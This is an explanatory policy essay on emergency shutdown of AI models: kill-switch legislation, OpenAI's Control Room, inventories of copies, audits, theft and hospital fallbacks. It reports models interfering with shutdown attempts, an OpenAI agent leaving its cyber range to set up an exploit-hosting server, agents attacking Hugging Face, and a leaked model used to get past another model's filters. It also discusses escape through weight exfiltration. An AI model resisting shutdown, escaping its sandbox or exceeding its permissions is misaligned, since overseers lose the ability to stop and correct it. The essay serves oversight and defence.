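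| Disable a capability | Let the model read files but not send messages | A separate switch for each tool |
| Return to an earlier version | Send all requests to last year's model | The old version, ready to run on enough servers |
| Stop inference | Refuse every request to the model | A control outside the model that every server obeys |
| Shut down everywhere | Stop public, internal and partners' copies | A complete list of copies and the right to stop each one |

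Slowing a service can be an effective way to limit harmful use. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it again only after several months.

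Taking away a tool is usually more dependable than retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common form of further training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. But a model with no connection to a mail server cannot send email, however someone words the request.

A developer can also intervene in a single session. OpenAI has built a monitor that follows everything an agent does during a long task, instead of judging one action at a time. If the monitor detects the agent bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and trained them to do better. A user's typed instruction to stop is therefore a weaker safeguard than a control outside the model.

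### Shutdown capabilities in the bill and the AI Act

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would oblige Homeland Security to require that companies be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The bill lists stopping inference and shutting down separately but defines neither. Shutting down presumably also covers the software around the model, but a company could argue that it means the same as stopping inference.

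Homeland Security would only have to *consider* requiring companies to be able to take milder measures, namely slowing a model, disabling a capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It could therefore issue a rule that requires no measure between suspending some customers and cutting off all of them. The binding rule would be due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the department's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due within 180 days, so companies might have to build the controls before seeing the government's advice.

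Other bills could supply some of the technical detail. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents, according to *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act nine days later.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Digital Omnibus postponed this and other requirements until December 2027 or August 2028. Article 14 would let a user, such as a nurse, stop the system in one hospital, whereas the controls in the American bill would let a developer stop a model for every customer.

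The words "in a safe state" matter when a machine or agent is stopped in the middle of a task. A robot carrying a crate should put it down before powering off, and an agent moving money between two accounts should not stop after debiting one but before crediting the other. But a developer should not rely on the model to complete or undo its task, because a model that is out of control could use the time allowed for this to do something else. Ordinary software should complete or reverse the transfer instead.

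### What has to be ready before an emergency

A developer needs a current inventory of every running copy, including test versions, fine-tuned versions and copies on partners' servers. This inventory does not cover the agents that customers build on the models, which can be harder to trace. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, complained that nobody can see the agents in American networks or verify who built them.

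Each agent also needs its own revocable credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. If a hundred agents share one password, a hospital cannot lock out one without locking out the rest. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes add some protection, because an agent that loses its right to renew them will soon lose access even if the hospital's attempt to block it fails.

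The stop command has to work on every host and in every region. Developers often share this control with cloud companies, so O'Brien and colleagues advise them to include in their emergency plans any partner that holds the weights or supplies computing power. Developers may also need finer controls than an off switch. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in real time, so it had to cut off both.

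Somebody must have the authority to use these controls at any hour. Anyone on Toyota's production line could stop the line by pulling an Andon cord. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in a similar way, and that they decide in advance who takes over if senior managers are unavailable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise recommends letting both technical staff and leaders order an emergency pause.

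An engineer who sees an agent breaking into another company's network at 3 a.m. should be able to pause the model without first getting a vice-president's approval. This would cause more false alarms, but they are acceptable if the pause is short. Restarting the model should require more senior approval than stopping it, since restarting is rarely as urgent.

Some stops will need to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks instructions for designing a new pathogen, because stopping the model after a user has received them would be too late. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends setting thresholds for automatic stops in advance and keeping continuous logs. The developer should store those logs where its AI agents cannot change them.

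### Stopping the model, its programs and the hardware

Stopping a model may not stop what it has already started, such as a program, a task scheduled for midnight or a server rented from another company.

In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an OpenAI model went outside its cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It used real accounts and services, and set up a server on the public internet to help direct traffic. The server also hosted code for exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reported that the setup did not work and that the server remained until the evaluation ended. If the setup had worked, refusing the model's next request would not have taken the server down.

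| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model's requests | New answers and new commands | Programs, scheduled tasks and accounts that the agent has already set up |
| End the agent's programs and revoke its credentials | Its activity on the systems that the company can reach | Anything on systems the company does not know about |
| Cut power to the servers | Everything running on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and jobs that restart automatically on other machines |

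In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the controls must work without the model's cooperation. Cutting the power does this best, because a machine cannot run software without electricity. But it can also halt other customers' work in the same data centre, and it erases the servers' temporary memory, which may contain evidence. It is usually better to first disconnect the affected servers from the network, then refuse the model's requests, end the agent's programs, copy the evidence, and cut the power only if something is still running.

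### How quickly developers can stop a model

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that stops research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A separate monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of models in training and can raise an alert or pause a job itself.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and, since it doesn't, refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software uses a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop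 immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and computing power. If a hospital relied on the model, the design would need an automatic fallback, because a fault in the control system could otherwise cut off the hospital's access to the model.

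Control Room covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and is being extended to the company's other research. It does not cover OpenAI's public services, which have their own procedures for taking models down and handling emergencies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, likewise separates safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The 35-second limit therefore does not apply to ChatGPT or to a start-up's agent in a hospital. It also applies only to the model's output, so it does not include the time OpenAI would need to find and end programs that an agent had started elsewhere.

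If 700 agents each ran one command a second, they could run 24,500 commands in the 35 seconds before the stop took full effect. OpenAI has reduced this risk by training models without internet access. If a model reaches the internet anyway and monitoring detects it, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Comparable figures from other organisations are scarce, and they measure different things. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during the cyber range test, and the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's time comes from shutting down a public service in June, when it had to withdraw two models.

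| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research job | Decision to stop the job | The job can get no more output | Up to 35 seconds |
| AISI's cyber range test | Detection of unusual activity | Activity contained | About an hour |
| Claude Fable 5 in June | Arrival of the government's letter | Users lose access | Less than five hours |
| OpenAI's agents in July | Agents regain internet access | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | At least 11 days |

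A faster switch would have made almost no difference in July, because the security team did not know what the agents were doing. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to check a severe alert. If they used all of that time and then ordered a stop, the 35-second halt would account for about 2% of the total delay. A law that sets a maximum halt time should therefore also limit the time allowed to investigate severe alerts.

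### Checking that every copy is off

To prove that a model is off, a company has to account for every copy. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each on its own group of servers and able to run 50 agents at once. It sends a stop command, and 9,990 copies stop. The company could truthfully announce that it has stopped 99.9% of them, but the remaining ten could still run 500 agents, compared with the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face in July.

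For most products, a recall that reached 99.9% of units would be an excellent result. Tesla's over-the-air update to Autopilot reached 98.8% of the recalled cars, far more than most recalls achieve. If a recall leaves ten out of 10,000 faulty kettles in use, the expected number of fires falls by about 99.9%, because a fire in one kitchen does not make kettles elsewhere more dangerous.

An AI model that can copy itself is different. Suppose each of the ten remaining copies has a 5% chance of sending its weights to an outside server before anyone finds it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy escapes is about 40%:

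1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The copies are all the same model, however, so they may behave alike. In the extreme case, either all of them would escape or none would. The chance of an escape would then be 5% whether one copy or 10,000 were still running, and it would not fall until the developer had stopped the last one. A real fleet would probably fall between these two cases.

The percentage is a better guide if the model cannot spread. If it gives bad medical advice, for example, ten copies still running out of 10,000 will give about 0.1% as much bad advice as before.

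An auditor also cannot rely on a small sample, as companies often can when checking a drug recall. A random sample of 50 of the 10,000 copies has about a 95% chance of missing all ten running copies, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 35% chance of missing them all.

The developer therefore has to reconcile its inventory to zero, which means accounting for every copy. In this example, staff find that six of the ten copies are in a data centre that has lost its connection to the control system, three are on a cloud partner's servers, and one is on a forgotten test machine. They stop all ten. They then compare their list with the cloud companies' bills, discover two more copies that nobody had recorded, and stop those too, bringing the total to 10,002 copies found and 10,002 stopped. The two unrecorded copies are the most worrying part of the result, because a list that missed two may have missed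 others.

Technical records can help to find copies of a model that are still running. Heavy chip use on a server that should be idle suggests that something is running, and network records may show outputs leaving the building, but neither shows which model is responsible. A digital fingerprint of the weights can identify an exact copy, though even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. An investigator would need to combine several kinds of record, preferably including some that the developer does not control.

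The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order. Homeland Security would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry (data the system records automatically), an inspection or other forensic work. This is much stronger than the Federal Trade Commission's order against Everalbum, which accepted the company's sworn statement. However, the bill sets no deadline for the check and does not define what counts as complete.

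Even a thorough audit cannot prove that nobody has a secret copy of the model, so the auditor's report should state which companies, regions and dates the search covered. The auditor should also get records directly from cloud hosts, because a company that has lost track of a copy may give an incomplete list in good faith.

### Keeping the model as evidence

A company that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry. Investigators could then run the model in isolation to find out why it failed, and check whether a repaired version still has the fault. They would also need the logs, the agent's instructions and a record of its tools.

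The company should start preserving evidence while it is stopping the model, because some evidence can disappear quickly. The agents' message board, for example, disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt its crashed system in July. The bill requires preservation "as soon as practicable", which may be too vague for records that a server overwrites every hour.

The clear advantage of deletion is that nobody can restart or steal the model afterwards. But if the company has lost track of a backup, deleting the main copy destroys the evidence, and the backup can still be run or stolen. Deletion also makes defence harder, because a copy of the model can help in training defences against it. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company obtains a copy of a leaked model that people are using to attack its service, and uses the copy to train its defences.

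The company can instead lock the weights away, as OpenAI did with its research model after the July attack. A law could also require two people, one from outside the company, to approve any decryption of a suspended model. The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify how securely a company must store the weights or for how long. Once the investigation and any court cases are over, an authority could order the company to delete the weights if the danger of keeping them outweighs their value.

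### Published, stolen and foreign copies

These controls work only if the model is on servers that the developer or its partners can reach. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

After publishing a model's files, a developer can still ask websites to remove them, and governments can ask cloud companies to cut off servers running a dangerous copy. These steps make the model harder to get and more expensive to run on a large scale. They do not stop copies running on private computers, and someone can upload the files elsewhere under another name.

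Warnings may help more. The developer can explain the fault, publish a repaired version and tell organisations what an attack would look like. Software companies can fix the weaknesses the model exploits, and banks and hospitals can tighten access to their systems. These defences work whoever holds the weights, and they are becoming more urgent. After the July incident, OpenAI warned that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable of finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

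A dangerous open-weight model can force a developer to withdraw a different, hosted model. In the hypothetical case of the leaked model, attackers use it to write requests that get past the filters of a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's developer cannot recall the leaked model, so it shuts down the hosted one.

A stolen copy is harder to deal with than a published one because the developer may not know that it exists, and the thief has no reason to respond to a request. The best time to stop a theft is while the files are still being copied. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them at one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the servers that store them to 10 megabits per second, copying would take about nine days, leaving much more time to detect the theft. After a theft, the developer can alert the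 police and cloud companies and help likely targets prepare.

When a model runs abroad, who controls the servers matters more than where they are. An American developer can stop a model on its own servers in Frankfurt with the same command it uses in Virginia. If a foreign partner holds the weights, the developer depends on the partner's cooperation and on local law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States where the law permits, but that power would not extend to switching off a foreign company's servers. Maldonado suggests sanctions or other remedies under international law, which might pressure a company but would rarely work within hours.

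Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether to publish the weights and whether any partner may hold them. It could offer a hosted version for several months first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Some faults take longer to emerge, but the developer could withdraw the model during those months. Its contracts with partners should give it the right to order a stop, and before receiving the weights, each partner should show that it can carry out such an order.

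### Switching off a model that hospitals need

Shutting down a new product is relatively easy. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had time to become important to many other products. They worry that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses depend on them, particularly if a cautious company would lose customers to a less cautious one.

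If a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients, a sudden shutdown may force nurses to take over hundreds of cases. An electricity company might lose its demand forecasts on the coldest evening of the year. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown in such industries could cost lives. They recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with these customers in advance and write the requirement into contracts.

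A staged shutdown can reduce the harm by first removing the abilities that make the model dangerous. The timetable below covers a hypothetical case in which agents have ignored commands to stop but the model's written answers still seem safe.

| Time after the decision | Most customers | Hospitals on a list approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | All access ends | Agents stop, but staff can still ask the model questions |
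| Within one hour | An earlier version becomes available where there is capacity | Nurses begin ranking urgent patients themselves |
| Within eight hours | No change | The hospital moves to the earlier version, and access to the suspended model ends |

The exception for hospitals is a risk. In the hypothetical case of the leaked model, the company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. A developer should make no exception if the model's answers are dangerous or if the copies serving hospitals could escape. The hospital would then have to switch to its fallback at once, so it should practise the switch with the model turned off.

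An earlier version is not always a safe fallback, because it may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to withdraw earlier versions too if they cannot tell whether going back would solve the problem. The developer may also have too few servers ready to run the earlier version. If it can handle only a fifth of the normal traffic, the developer needs to have decided beforehand that hospitals and power companies come first. For some tasks, keeping AI out altogether may be safer than relying on a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

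Restarting a suspended model can also cause trouble. In one incident at OpenAI, an automatic safeguard paused some of the systems that assign computing power to models, while other systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and knocked out many of the servers running the models, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. A developer should therefore restart a suspended model a few copies at a time and keep hospitals on their fallback until the model has run safely elsewhere.
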